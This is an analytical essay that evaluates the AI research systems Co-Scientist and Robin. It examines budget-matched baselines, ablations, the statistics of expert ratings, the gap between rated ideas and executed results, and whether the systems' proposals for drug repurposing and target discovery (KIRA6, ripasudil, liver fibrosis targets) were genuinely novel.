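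Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sets out a rule for comparing systems with unequal budgets. A multi-agent system's win counts in favour of its design only if the simpler alternative used at least as many resources. If the simpler alternative does as well or better while using no more resources, the design has added nothing. By this rule, Co-Scientist's lead over its rivals does not show whether its design helped. A model that matched Co-Scientist while using fewer resources would be much more informative, so the remark about competitive newer models deserves more attention than the headline result.

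The budgets can differ by more than people expect. Suppose that K agents debate for T rounds, and that from the second round on each agent reads the others' latest messages. In tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, the debate costs as much as this number of independent answers:

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here, r is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the prompt and the answer. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt, r is 0.5 and the formula gives 10 + 10 = 20. So a short debate among five agents should have to beat 20 independent answers, but researchers often compare it with only one.

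Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies, mostly of question answering, and found 123 results in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared or reversed once the single model could also generate several answers. Data from Choi and colleagues (2025), averaged over 14 pairings of models and tests, show how this happens. A debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer, but a majority vote among the five agents' opening answers, taken before the debate, was right 74.7% of the time.

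Other work on reasoning problems has had similar results. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 open models in more than 5,500 runs and found that debate used 3.4 times as many tokens and that all of its gains disappeared when budgets were matched. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents did better when both had equal budgets of thinking tokens.

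This does not carry over directly to scientific hypotheses, because nobody can take a majority vote among 20 different ideas about leukaemia. For open-ended output, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a different baseline, in which a model reads many independent drafts and selects or combines them in a single call. For Co-Scientist, that would mean spending the budget of a full run on separate Gemini drafts, with the same access to the literature, and then asking Gemini once to choose the best.

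The few equal-budget tests of systems that search for new ideas are kinder to agents. *EULER* (2026), a paper on mathematical discovery, set the same caps on tokens, tools, candidates and computing cost for each arrangement, and counted verified solutions. A single agent averaged 9.6, several copies of one model in different roles averaged 11.1, and a team of different models averaged 12.8. In *One Hypothesis Is Not Enough* (2026), an agent that repeatedly diagnosed and repaired its hypotheses about a database of linked facts did better than a generator that took the best of an equal number of independent tries. (The tries were equal in number, which doesn't guarantee that they cost the same.)

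A plausible reason for the difference is that these agents got information from outside the conversation. EULER's team could verify a solution, and the repairing agent could query the database to see which part of a hypothesis failed. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that agents that all start with the same evidence cannot create new information by talking, although the extra computation may still help them use what they have. If outside information is the reason, Co-Scientist's literature searches probably contribute more than its debates. The EULER result also suggests that Google might benefit from having another company's model do the criticism.

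### Removing one part at a time

An ablation would test guesses of this kind. The researcher removes or disables one component, reruns the system and compares the results. *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (2026) lays out a good ablation design for a hypothesis generator. It compares the full system, a direct answer from the model, a model that revises its own answer, and three versions of the system that each lack one part, such as the external search. The plan is to run each condition ten times on each of three problem set-ups, for a total of 180 runs, and the paper warns that these do not amount to 180 independent problems.

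Ablations of related systems mostly show that the components help. Like Co-Scientist, *EvoScientist* (2026) improves its ideas over repeated rounds. With this process removed entirely, it lost to the full version on novelty in 80% of comparisons and on feasibility in 83%. *YouRA* (2026) removed four components of a research agent in turn, and each removal lowered the overall score. Soundness and significance fell more than novelty.

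The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites VirSci, a virtual community of scientists that scored 5.24 on novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single-agent system. VirSci did best with eight members and five rounds of discussion. *EvoSci* (2026), which tested another idea generator, found that very large teams wasted effort on coordination and worked in conflicting directions.

Removing a component in a simple ablation usually also reduces the amount of computing, so the reduced system may do worse only because it does less. This makes one of the YouRA team's results hard to interpret: they found no reliable difference in how much performance dropped when they removed each of its four components. A fair ablation gives the saved computing to the remaining components.

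*Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) comes close to this. It fixed both the pool of ideas and the budget for improving them, and varied only how that budget was allocated. Generating and reranking ideas produced no strong ones. Refining every idea worked, but refining a random subset gave a similar yield with far fewer total resources, and a method designed to avoid near-duplicates did best overall. The study used ratings in place of real experiments, so it shares some of the weakness of Co-Scientist's own score. Still, it raises the possibility that Co-Scientist, which uses a lot of computing to decide which hypotheses deserve further work, could do about as well by choosing them at random. An experiment could test this by giving the evolution agent randomly chosen hypotheses instead of the tournament's winners and measuring how much worse the final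 proposals are. This would take few resources, and blinded scientists should rate the proposals instead of the judge whose usefulness is in doubt.

### Robin has no comparison

Ghareeb and colleagues report no comparison with a plain model, another hypothesis-generating system, or drugs chosen by people. Their solvent control can't show whether Robin was a good way to find the drugs.

The researchers could have run the missing test with the equipment they already had. They could have asked o4-mini, with a web search and one prompt, for five drugs that might increase phagocytosis, and asked a pharmacologist who knows the eye for five more. They could then have tested these 10 and Robin's first five picks in the same assay under coded labels. The plain model would have had a real chance of doing well, because at least one of Robin's five picks was already in the literature. Robin's search had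 found a paper in which the compound Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in donated human cells.

Ghareeb and colleagues present the second round, in which ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, as evidence that Robin refines its hypotheses by learning from experiments. Both drugs block the same enzyme, ROCK, and a language model that has just read about one ROCK inhibitor may well suggest another without any data from the cells. To support the claim, the team would have to run an ablation, repeating the second round without the laboratory data or with the results shuffled among the drugs, and see whether ripasudil still ranks near the top.

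## What human experts rated and what their ratings show

Co-Scientist's agents learn during a run what their own judge rates highly, but not what working scientists would, so expert ratings avoid the circularity of the Elo comparison. The Co-Scientist team ran two expert studies. In the first, biomedical researchers compared the system with three other AI models, and in the second, oncologists rated its proposals for repurposing drugs. Robin's team used experts only to write and check the instructions for its AI judge.

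### Eleven goals and four systems

The team asked the experts who had set the 15 research goals to assess answers to 11 of them from Co-Scientist, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1. The experts ranked the four systems from 1 (most preferred) to 4 and rated each answer's novelty and impact from 1 to 5. The rubric defined a novel hypothesis as one that, "to the best of the expert's knowledge", nobody had published in any form. For a high impact rating, a hypothesis had to address a significant open question and have the potential to advance understanding or lead to practical uses.

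Co-Scientist came first on all three measures, with an average rank of 2.36, a novelty rating of 3.64 and an impact rating of 3.09.

Co-Scientist's lead in the ranking is tiny. If experts ranked four systems at random, each system's expected rank would be 2.5. The standard error of its average rank over 11 goals would be about 0.34 (the standard deviation of a single rank, about 1.12, divided by the square root of 11). Co-Scientist's average rank was 0.14 better than 2.5, which is less than half a standard error. A system with no advantage would do at least that well about 40% of the time.

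If no expert gave two systems the same rank, the ranks also show that the systems were close. The four ranks add up to 10 on each goal, or 110 over 11 goals. Co-Scientist's ranks added up to 26, which leaves 84 for the other three systems, or 28 each on average. The runner-up did at least as well as that average, so its total was 27 or 28. Co-Scientist would have lost its lead if one expert had ranked the runner-up just ahead of it, instead of just behind, on a single goal. Chance alone usually produces a clearer winner. When four equally good systems are ranked at random on 11 goals, the best average rank is typically about 2.1, compared with 2.4 for Co-Scientist.

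A study of this size could only have detected a big difference, so these results don't prove that the four systems were equally good. Co-Scientist would have needed an average rank of about 1.8 to be distinguishable from chance. Reliably detecting a true advantage of 0.14 would have required more than 500 goals.

The novelty and impact ratings are nearly as uncertain. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, which is typical of a five-point scale, the 95% interval around an average of 11 ratings would extend about 0.7 points in each direction. Co-Scientist's average impact rating of 3.09, almost exactly the middle of the scale, would then have an interval from 2.4 to 3.8.

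Gottweis and Natarajan acknowledge that the sample was small, but still write that the experts preferred Co-Scientist's output and that their preferences appeared to agree with the Elo ratings. That agreement adds little evidence, because the four systems' ranks are so close that the experts' order is mostly noise, and two unrelated rankings of four systems would put the same one first a quarter of the time. The preprint is more careful and calls for larger studies before anyone draws reliable conclusions.

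The experts didn't rank o3-mini-high or DeepSeek R1, the newer reasoning models that had been competitive in the tournament. They also didn't rank the human "best guesses", so the study can't show whether Co-Scientist's hypotheses are better than a scientist's.

### Experts judging their own questions

Someone who sets a research goal knows the field and what would count as a useful answer. But only seven experts set the 15 goals, so at least one of them must have judged more than one of the 11. If that expert liked long reports with many references, the preference would have affected the ratings for each of those goals. The 11 results are therefore not fully independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than calculated above.

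The preprint's description of the study does not mention blinding, although the trade-press report on the published paper calls the comparisons blinded. Removing the systems' names would only partly blind the raters, because Co-Scientist's long reports are easy to recognise.

Each expert in the Co-Scientist study had already written down a best guess. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists rated AI hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and they were more willing overall to adopt them. The Co-Scientist experts may have reacted the same way, in which case their ratings partly measure how close the AI's answer was to their own.

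In the same survey, a hypothesis's probability of being true influenced scientists' willingness to adopt it more than twice as much as its novelty or its feasibility did. The preference for safe ideas was strongest in biology and medicine, where a failed experiment is expensive. If Co-Scientist's experts were typical, their general preference rankings mostly reflect which answer seemed most likely to be right.

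### Seventy-eight drug proposals

In the second study, six oncologists from one hospital rated 78 of Co-Scientist's proposals for repurposing drugs. They answered 15 questions about each proposal, and most of their ratings were favourable.

Co-Scientist wrote the proposals as Specific Aims pages, the one-page summaries in grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each page describes a gap in knowledge, a hypothesis and the experiments that would test it. The format suits a rating study because many medical researchers know it and its fixed layout makes 78 proposals easier to compare, but it is meant to persuade a committee to fund the work.

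An oncologist removed the implausible proposals before the six oncologists rated the rest, which raised the average quality of what they saw. If Co-Scientist wrote 100 proposals, 50 of them sound, and the oncologist removed 40 of the unsound ones, the raters would see 60 proposals, of which 83% were sound. This filtering is sensible if the aim is to find drugs to test, but it means the ratings describe the combined work of Co-Scientist and an oncologist. To estimate what the system does alone, a reader would need to know how many proposals the oncologist removed.

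The raters also had no proposals written by people to compare with the AI's. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) showed why this matters in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, where specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, reviewed proposals by a language model and by other specialists. The AI proposals averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the specialists' proposals 4.84, so the AI did well with a score that would look mediocre on its own. Whether favourable ratings from the six oncologists would be impressive likewise depends on whether they would have rated their colleagues' proposals lower or higher.

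Raters often form one general impression and repeat it across questions, so the 15 questions give less information than 15 independent ratings would. In the NLP study, reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73). The correlation with feasibility was only 0.10, so reviewers' overall opinion of an idea had little to do with whether they thought it could be carried out.

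Using six raters from one hospital causes a similar problem. They probably see similar patients, follow the same treatment guidelines and discuss the same papers. A drug that looks promising to one of them is likely to look promising to the rest, even if it doesn't work.

### What a plausibility rating measures

An oncologist who calls a drug proposal plausible has found no obvious flaw in it and nothing that contradicts what they know. This judgment is useful because it can save a laboratory from spending months on a drug that never reaches the tumour. But far more ideas fit current knowledge than are true. Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail, even though specialists considered nearly all of them plausible at the start.

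Good writing can raise a proposal's rating without improving the idea. When a person writes a proposal with a named mechanism, a tidy list of aims and a paragraph on risks, it is often fair to infer that they thought hard about the problem, because writing it takes knowledge and effort. A language model can produce the same kind of proposal in seconds, whether the idea is good or bad. Bao and colleagues warn that "fluent text substitutes for genuine insight".

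Si and colleagues tried to limit the effect by giving the human writers and the AI the same template, with fields for the problem, motivation, method, experiment plan and fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and the first author checked that each human proposal had kept its content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

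The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words, compared with 902 for the specialists' proposals. The extra detail could explain some of the novelty gap, though it would be odd for length to raise novelty so much and the overall score so little (4.85 for the AI, 4.68 for the specialists).

The description of Co-Scientist's 11-goal study mentions no rewriting of this kind. Presentation may matter more there than in the NLP study, because only Co-Scientist's answers had gone through repeated rewriting. In the oncology study, the same system produced every page, so polish couldn't have favored one competitor over another, but it could have raised all 78 scores.

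### How much experts agree

If one expert rates a proposal 8 and another rates it 3, its score depends mostly on who rated it. Researchers therefore measure how much raters agree, which they can do in several ways.

The simplest is to count how often two raters give the same answer. This is misleading when most answers are favourable. If two oncologists each said yes to a random 80% of proposals, they would give the same answer 68% of the time (64% both yes, 4% both no) without having read a word. Kappa corrects for this:

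Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two oncologists gave the same answer on 75% of proposals, kappa would be (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. That is weak agreement, because they would be expected to agree on 68% of proposals by chance.

Kappa works best when the same people rate the same items, which is rarely the case in large studies. Si and colleagues instead randomly split each proposal's reviewers into two groups. They used one group's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the proposals, then checked whether the other group put them on the same side. The two groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 71.9% for papers on language models submitted in 2024 to ICLR, another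 leading AI conference. Si and colleagues think the most likely reason for the lower agreement is that the proposals had no results, whereas conference reviewers can see how the experiments turned out.

*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) contains a second analysis of the same reviews. It covers 98 proposals, half by AI and half by people, with 228 novelty ratings in total. When the researchers split the ratings of each proposal in two, the halves had a correlation of 0.262. Each half usually contained just one rating, so they used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of all the ratings together:

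Adjusted correlation = 2 × 0.262 / (1 + 0.262) = 0.415

The 95% interval is wide, from 0.113 to 0.605. Under the general form of the formula, each proposal would need roughly a dozen raters per panel for a good measurement, meaning a correlation of 0.8 between two panels. Most proposals in the NLP study had two or three raters.

Ranking a few proposals on the same question seems to be easier. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), individual reviewers' rankings correlated at 0.61 with the panel's average ranking. GPT-4.1, the best AI judge in that comparison, reached 0.48.

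Ratings can be useful even when reviewers disagree, because individual errors partly cancel out in a large average. Si and colleagues had more than 100 reviews each of the AI and human ideas, so they could establish that the AI ideas seemed more novel as a group, even though their reviewers disagreed about nearly every idea. But a laboratory with money for only five experiments needs to pick out the best individual ideas, and it can't do that from noisy ratings. Co-Scientist's study had only 11 goals, too few for the errors to cancel out. The experts also judged answers to questions they had set themselves, so there was probably no second opinion to compare with their rankings.

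### When researchers carried out the ideas

Even perfect agreement among experts would not show that their preferred ideas work in practice. The best direct evidence comes from a follow-up to the NLP study.

In the original ratings, the AI's ideas scored higher than the specialists' for novelty in three statistical tests, and the differences in feasibility were too small to be reliable. The comparison was a little unfair to the specialists, though. Of the 49 who wrote proposals, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, which makes it roughly a median idea. The AI system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which about 200 were distinct, and the reviewers saw proposals from the top-ranked ones.

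Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of these ideas. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea from a preferred topic, without being told whether a person or the AI had written it. Nineteen got a specialist's idea and 24 got one of the AI's. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours each, and produced working code and a short paper. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the results.

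The table shows the average scores from 1 to 10, before and after the researchers did the work.

| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Specialists' ideas, before | Specialists' ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell by one to two points on every measure, while scores for the specialists' ideas changed little on three of the four. The difference between the two changes is statistically significant on all four measures. Afterwards the specialists' ideas had higher average scores, but with 43 projects this reversal could be due to chance. The study therefore supports the claim that the AI's advantage disappeared, but is only weak evidence that its ideas were worse.

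Poor implementation doesn't seem to explain the result. The reviewers gave both groups almost the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, although the researchers spent somewhat less time on the AI ideas (94 hours versus 113).

Luck in the choice of ideas probably explains part of why the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell further than the specialists'. The 24 AI ideas started with an average expected-effectiveness score of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for the AI ideas in the original study. The 19 ideas from specialists started slightly below their group's average of 5.10. Because the ratings are noisy, some of the AI ideas' initial lead was likely luck, which disappears when new reviewers score the work. If both groups had started at their original averages, the AI ideas' score would have fallen about 1.1 points further than the specialists' instead of 1.8,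 which is still a large difference.

The reviewers' comments suggest what happened to the rest. Before the experiments, reviewers tended to assume they would succeed. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". After the experiments, reviewers could see whether the method had beaten a simple alternative, and often it hadn't. They also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and unsuitable measurements, which reviewers who saw only the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

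Reviewers had also given some AI proposals credit for plans that turned out to be impractical. One proposal would have recruited native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six of the AI ideas lost a human study in this way, while none of the specialists' ideas did. The conclusions stayed the same when those six were excluded, so unrealistic plans were only a small part of the problem.

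Like those first reviewers, an oncologist reading a Specific Aims page is judging an experiment that nobody has done, and a favourable rating may well mean that the drug would be valuable if it worked. The problem could be worse for Co-Scientist than for the NLP system, because Co-Scientist's tournament repeatedly selects the most convincing proposals, and the longer the list, the more persuasive a wrong idea at the top can be.

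The study's NLP results still may not apply to leukaemia. All its ideas concerned prompting, or finding better ways to instruct a language model, and the AI that wrote them dates from mid-2024. A drug-repurposing proposal concerns a compound whose chemistry and side effects researchers have often studied for years, which leaves less room for unfounded claims. But cells are harder to predict than benchmark scores. Si and colleagues list Co-Scientist and Robin among the projects that had carried out only one or two AI ideas, too few for a statistically significant conclusion about the quality of such systems' ideas. Both teams in fact tested more than two drugs, though neither tested close to 43.

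### Do higher ratings go with better results?

The drop in the AI's average score doesn't by itself show that ratings fail to predict results. Raters could score every hypothesis too high and still rank them correctly, and the ranking is what matters for choosing which ones to test.

Si and colleagues also checked this and found that, across the 43 projects, scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated on most measures. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so more exciting proposals tended to produce less exciting papers. With only 24 AI ideas and a few noisy ratings each, the negative correlation is weak evidence of a real negative relationship. Noise in both sets of ratings would also make any real relationship look weaker. But the result is consistent with the forecasting studies by Wen and colleagues and by Sehwag and colleagues, in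 which specialists also did poorly.

Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly looked for cheaper ways to measure outcomes, because few teams can pay for some 4,400 hours of research to evaluate 43 ideas. *HindSight* (2026) gives an idea generator only the literature up to a certain date, then compares its ideas with papers published later. AI judges' ratings diverged from this measure of impact, and the judges overvalued ideas that merely sounded novel. The method requires no new experiments, but a correct idea that other researchers didn't soon pursue would score badly. *HindSight* also tested AI judges rather than people, so it offers only indirect evidence about the oncologists.

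If only the drugs that oncologists rate well reach the laboratory, nobody learns whether the low ratings were right. *rTaste* (2026), a study of research judgement in AI agents, points out the same gap in some systems that record predictions for each hypothesis, run small pilot experiments and then test only the best-supported hypotheses in full. These systems never test their predictions about the other hypotheses at full scale.

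Carrying out an idea is also an imperfect test of it because, as *IdeaScientist* notes, the result depends partly on the skill of the person doing the work. A sound drug hypothesis can fail in the laboratory because someone chose the wrong dose or a cell line that lacks the drug's target. An expert who had rightly rated it highly would then appear to be wrong.

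## Whether the hypotheses were new

Experts who rate novelty can only compare a hypothesis with what they have read, but both teams make claims about the whole published record. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Co-Scientist's output as "novel hypotheses", and Ghareeb and colleagues write that ripasudil "has never previously been proposed" for treating dry AMD. A single earlier paper can refute such a claim, but confirming one is harder because a literature search can miss relevant papers.

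### Grades of novelty

A drug hypothesis usually connects a disease, a target (most often a protein that plays a part in the disease) and a drug that acts on the target. Researchers may have studied all three for decades without connecting them in this way. So two hypotheses can both be "novel" even when one is a much bigger step than the other.

| What is new | What researchers already knew | What would refute the claim |
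|---|---|---|
| A target | The disease, and perhaps the protein, but no connection between them | A paper that links the protein to the disease |
| A drug for a known target | The protein matters in the disease | A test of the same drug against the disease |
| The use of a known drug class in a related disease | Drugs of this class may help with a similar disease | A proposal to use the class in this disease |
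| A link between published facts | Each step of the argument, but from separate papers | A paper that puts the steps together |

The grades overlap, since a link between published facts can lead to a new target or a new use for a drug. A new target is normally the biggest step because chemists can then look for many drugs that act on it. A new drug for a known target is a smaller step, but it may matter more to patients if the earlier drugs were too toxic to use.

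It is easy to generate a hypothesis that is new only in the sense that no one has proposed it before. Suppose there are 2,000 approved drugs and 5,000 diseases. Most of the ten million possible pairs have never been written about, so a program that picked pairs at random would nearly always propose a new use for a drug, but hardly ever a worthwhile one. It is harder to find a new pair that also has good evidence behind it.

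### How Co-Scientist looks for earlier work

Co-Scientist's reflection agent checks novelty in two passes. It first discards hypotheses that are clearly flawed or familiar, without using outside tools. It then searches the web for articles relevant to each remaining hypothesis, identifies which parts they already cover, and judges how new the rest is. This procedure is sensible, and much better than asking a language model whether a hypothesis is new without a search.

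The Co-Scientist team acknowledges two weaknesses in the system's literature search. One is that it relies on open-access papers. The agent may see only the abstract of a paywalled paper, which leaves out most of the content. If a laboratory tests 300 compounds on leukaemia cells and writes about the best two, the other 298 may appear only in a table that the agent never opens.

This affects obscure ideas much more than popular ones. Suppose the agent can read half of the relevant papers. It will miss an idea half the time if only one paper contains it, but only about one time in eight if three papers do. Suppose also that 40 of 100 draft hypotheses repeat an idea from a single earlier paper, and the other 60 are new. The agent would label 20 of those 40 as new, along with the 60, so a quarter of the hypotheses it labelled as new would already have been published.

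A literature search can also miss papers that use a different name for the same drug or a protein's gene. Researchers also call ripasudil K-115, for example, and the gene for the protein IRE1α is ERN1. A search limited to journals misses patents, and a single patent may claim a whole class of drugs for dozens of diseases, whether or not the inventors tested those uses.

The other weakness is that laboratories rarely publish failed experiments, so an idea may be missing from the literature because nobody thought of it, or because several groups tried it and gave up. A literature search can't show which. The second explanation is quite likely for a hypothesis that is obvious to specialists and cheap to test, and many drug-repurposing ideas are both. Treating a gap in the literature as a sign of novelty can therefore steer a system towards ideas that have already failed.

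An experienced scientist has some protection against this. People in a small field hear at conferences which ideas failed, and they can email the laboratory most likely to have tried an idea. Co-Scientist lets scientists add their own comments and reviews during a run, so a user who knows about a failed experiment can tell the system. But repurposing often involves a disease the researcher knows less well, where they won't have heard about the failures.

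### Robin's instructions on novelty

Robin's closest equivalent to a novelty check is in the reports that its search agent, Falcon, writes on each drug. Each report covers the drug's history, including any earlier use Falcon finds against the disease or a similar one. A novelty check should count earlier use against a drug, but Robin's judge does roughly the opposite. It puts existing evidence first and novelty last, so a successful earlier study of the same disease helps a drug win.

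The strictest novelty requirement is, oddly, in Robin's instructions for writing literature queries, which call for compounds that are new for the disease and that earlier studies have not tested. The instructions for writing drug proposals omit this condition. They do call for "novel" candidates, but novelty is the last of five criteria and should be "balanced with validation".

Robin's lists for ten other diseases include drugs that had already been approved or had already failed for the same disease. The first drug on its list for non-alcoholic steatohepatitis, a liver disease, is resmetirom, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved for that disease in 2024. The second drug for Friedreich's ataxia, an inherited nerve disease, is omaveloxolone, which the agency approved for it in 2023. The glaucoma list includes ripasudil, which Ghareeb and colleagues themselves describe as an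 approved glaucoma drug in Japan. The list for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, starts with pamrevlumab, which failed in a large trial in 2023, although the judge's instructions describe known failures as "a strong deterrent".

Ghareeb and colleagues used these lists to show that Robin works on many diseases, and a list that includes the standard treatment is at least pharmacologically sensible. Ripasudil could still be a new idea for dry AMD. But Robin's proposal is no evidence that the use is new, so the claim depends on how well the researchers checked it. They do not describe the search that led them to write "never".

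### KIRA6 for leukaemia

Co-Scientist proposed KIRA6, an experimental compound, for AML, and the compound then reduced the viability of AML cells in vitro. KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that detects when a cell's newly made proteins are misfolding and starts repairs that help the cell survive. Proteins often misfold in cancer cells, so these cells may depend on the repairs more than healthy cells do.

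The novelty check worked well for this proposal. Co-Scientist's review agent found that researchers had already explored IRE1α in AML, and it lowered its assessment of the proposal's novelty to moderate. Describing KIRA6 only as a novel candidate leaves out that it is a new drug for a known target.

The laboratory result also adds less if the earlier work had already given researchers reason to think that blocking IRE1α harms AML cells, because a compound that blocks it would then have had a good chance of working. A specialist in this protein could have picked KIRA6 from a supplier's catalogue. The result supports the claim that Co-Scientist can find a reasonable compound for a target that others have studied, which is useful, but it is weak evidence that the system finds connections that specialists miss.

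KIRA6 also only loosely fits the term "drug repurposing". Repurposing is usually attractive because doctors have already given the drug to people and know its side effects. No regulator has approved KIRA6 for any disease, so a company would have to develop it almost from the beginning.

### Three targets for liver fibrosis

The Co-Scientist team asked the system for new *epigenetic* targets for treating liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. Epigenetic targets are proteins that help switch genes on and off without changing the DNA sequence. The Co-Scientist paper reports that the system identified three "novel epigenetic targets", and that drugs aimed at these targets reduced scarring in small, lab-grown pieces of human liver tissue.

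The hypotheses may not reach the highest grade of novelty, because the team also writes that the targets had supporting preclinical evidence, meaning evidence from cells or animals. If that evidence concerned liver fibrosis, somebody had already linked these proteins to the disease, and the targets were new only in the sense that no approved treatment for it acts on them. Drug developers often use "novel target" this way. If the evidence came from scarring in other organs, such as the lungs or kidneys, the hypotheses applied a known idea to a related disease. That is newer, but still a modest step, because scarring works in similar ways in different organs.

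The experiment was also limited to targets that existing drugs act on, which let the team test them quickly. Such drugs exist mostly for well-studied proteins, so this requirement ruled out most of the least-studied ones. That was a reasonable choice for a first experiment, but it means the test couldn't show whether Co-Scientist can find a target that nobody had thought about.

A novelty claim would be much easier to assess if it came with the closest earlier work. For each target, the team could have listed the nearest published study and stated in a sentence what the hypothesis adds to it. Patent applicants have to address earlier work in a similar way. Co-Scientist's reflection agent already collects the material needed for such a comparison.

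### Ripasudil for dry AMD

Ghareeb and colleagues claim that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry AMD. They also write that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors, the class of drugs ripasudil belongs to, for dry AMD "for their effect on phagocytosis". These drugs block an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Other researchers had already suggested them for wet AMD, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina and leak.

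Because of that last phrase, the second claim would still be true if someone had already proposed a ROCK inhibitor for dry AMD for another reason, such as its potential to reduce inflammation. Each added condition makes a claim to be first more likely to be true, but less impressive.

The hypothesis rests on a chain of steps, and most of them were in print:

- *Phagocytosis declines in AMD.* Ghareeb and colleagues cite a paper by Inana and colleagues, published in 2018, which reports this decline and also reports that cells from umbilical tissue can reverse it. So the general strategy of restoring phagocytosis in AMD was not new either.
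- *Blocking ROCK increases phagocytosis.* They cite two papers by Mao and Finnemann. The more recent one, from 2021, reports that briefly blocking the enzyme is enough to restore phagocytosis in RPE cells that lack an important receptor for it.
- *Ripasudil blocks ROCK and is suitable for the eye.* Doctors in Japan already prescribe it for glaucoma.

The remaining step was to conclude that ripasudil might help in dry AMD by increasing phagocytosis.

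Some of this evidence came from research on AMD itself. The single paper that led Robin to Y-27632, the older ROCK inhibitor, is a 2023 paper on the role of RPE cells in AMD. It already contained the finding that a ROCK inhibitor helps RPE cells take up more debris, so it is a short step to propose Y-27632 as a candidate treatment. Ripasudil, the next step, belongs to the same drug class.

Robin also seems prone to proposing ROCK inhibitors. They make up nine of the 100 entries on its lists for ten other diseases: five for glaucoma, three for Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease (a nerve disorder) and one for pulmonary fibrosis. The five for glaucoma are unsurprising, since doctors already treat it with drugs of this class. The other four may also be reasonable, because the enzyme is active in many tissues. Still, a system that often proposes the same well-studied class is probably influenced by how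 much has been written about it.

Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge the earlier work. They present the result as evidence that Robin can generate new hypotheses "by synthesizing insights already present in the scientific literature", and they argue that links between existing findings are worth looking for because people find them slowly. Their main example is dabrafenib, a cancer drug that blocks a protein called BRAF. Scientists understood how it worked by 2010 but took another ten years to discover that it protects hearing, although the protection follows directly from blocking BRAF. They discovered the effect through a large screening experiment, not by reading the literature. Ghareeb and colleagues also cite delays of 22 years for ketamine and 13 years for KarXT.

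This is a good argument for looking for links, and a drug that works is just as useful if the facts that suggested it were already published. But all the examples are links that turned out to be right. Nobody keeps a list of the equally logical links that researchers tested and dropped, so the examples can't show how often this kind of reasoning works. Dabrafenib was found in a screen, which tests compounds without needing a reason for each one. The value of Robin's method depends on whether its links succeed more often than the alternatives, and we can't judge that from novelty alone.

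Drugs didn't have to be very novel to be selected in Robin's first round. One of the five it proposed was MFGE8, which the team also used as its positive control. Researchers already trusted MFGE8 to show that the test worked, so its success would not be much of a surprise.

KL001, the experimental compound that acts on the cells' internal clock, has a better claim to novelty than ripasudil. Eye researchers have known for decades that phagocytosis in RPE cells follows a daily rhythm, so the proposal to use KL001 also connects published facts. But the connection takes more steps, and it leads to a mechanism that other treatments for dry AMD don't use.

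### The bacterial test

Novelty is easier to test when someone already has the answer and has kept it private. Penadés, Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had such an answer about capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), the mobile DNA on which they compared Co-Scientist with other AI models. These elements sit in a bacterium's chromosome and sometimes carry genes that make a new host more dangerous or harder to treat.

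A cf-PICI makes its own shell but has to take its tail, the part that injects the DNA, from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Most phages can infect only a few closely related kinds of bacteria, which should limit each cf-PICI to those bacteria. But the researchers kept finding the same cf-PICIs in very different species.

The team had worked on these elements since 2015. Its explanation, which it had confirmed by experiment, was that the shells can leave the cell without a tail and pick up tails from different phages outside. A shell with a new tail can enter a new species. Penadés compared the tails to keys that let the element move from one home to another, in a BBC report that Slashdot quotes. (The BBC's summary has the "superbugs" themselves taking the tails, but it is the mobile DNA that uses them.)

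In 2024 the researchers gave Co-Scientist one page of background and two published papers and asked it how the elements reach so many species. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, a discussion with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, the system returned five ranked possible explanations within two days. The top one was that the elements use the tails of different phages. In an article that brianpeiris posted on the forum Lemmy, Penadés recalls being so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

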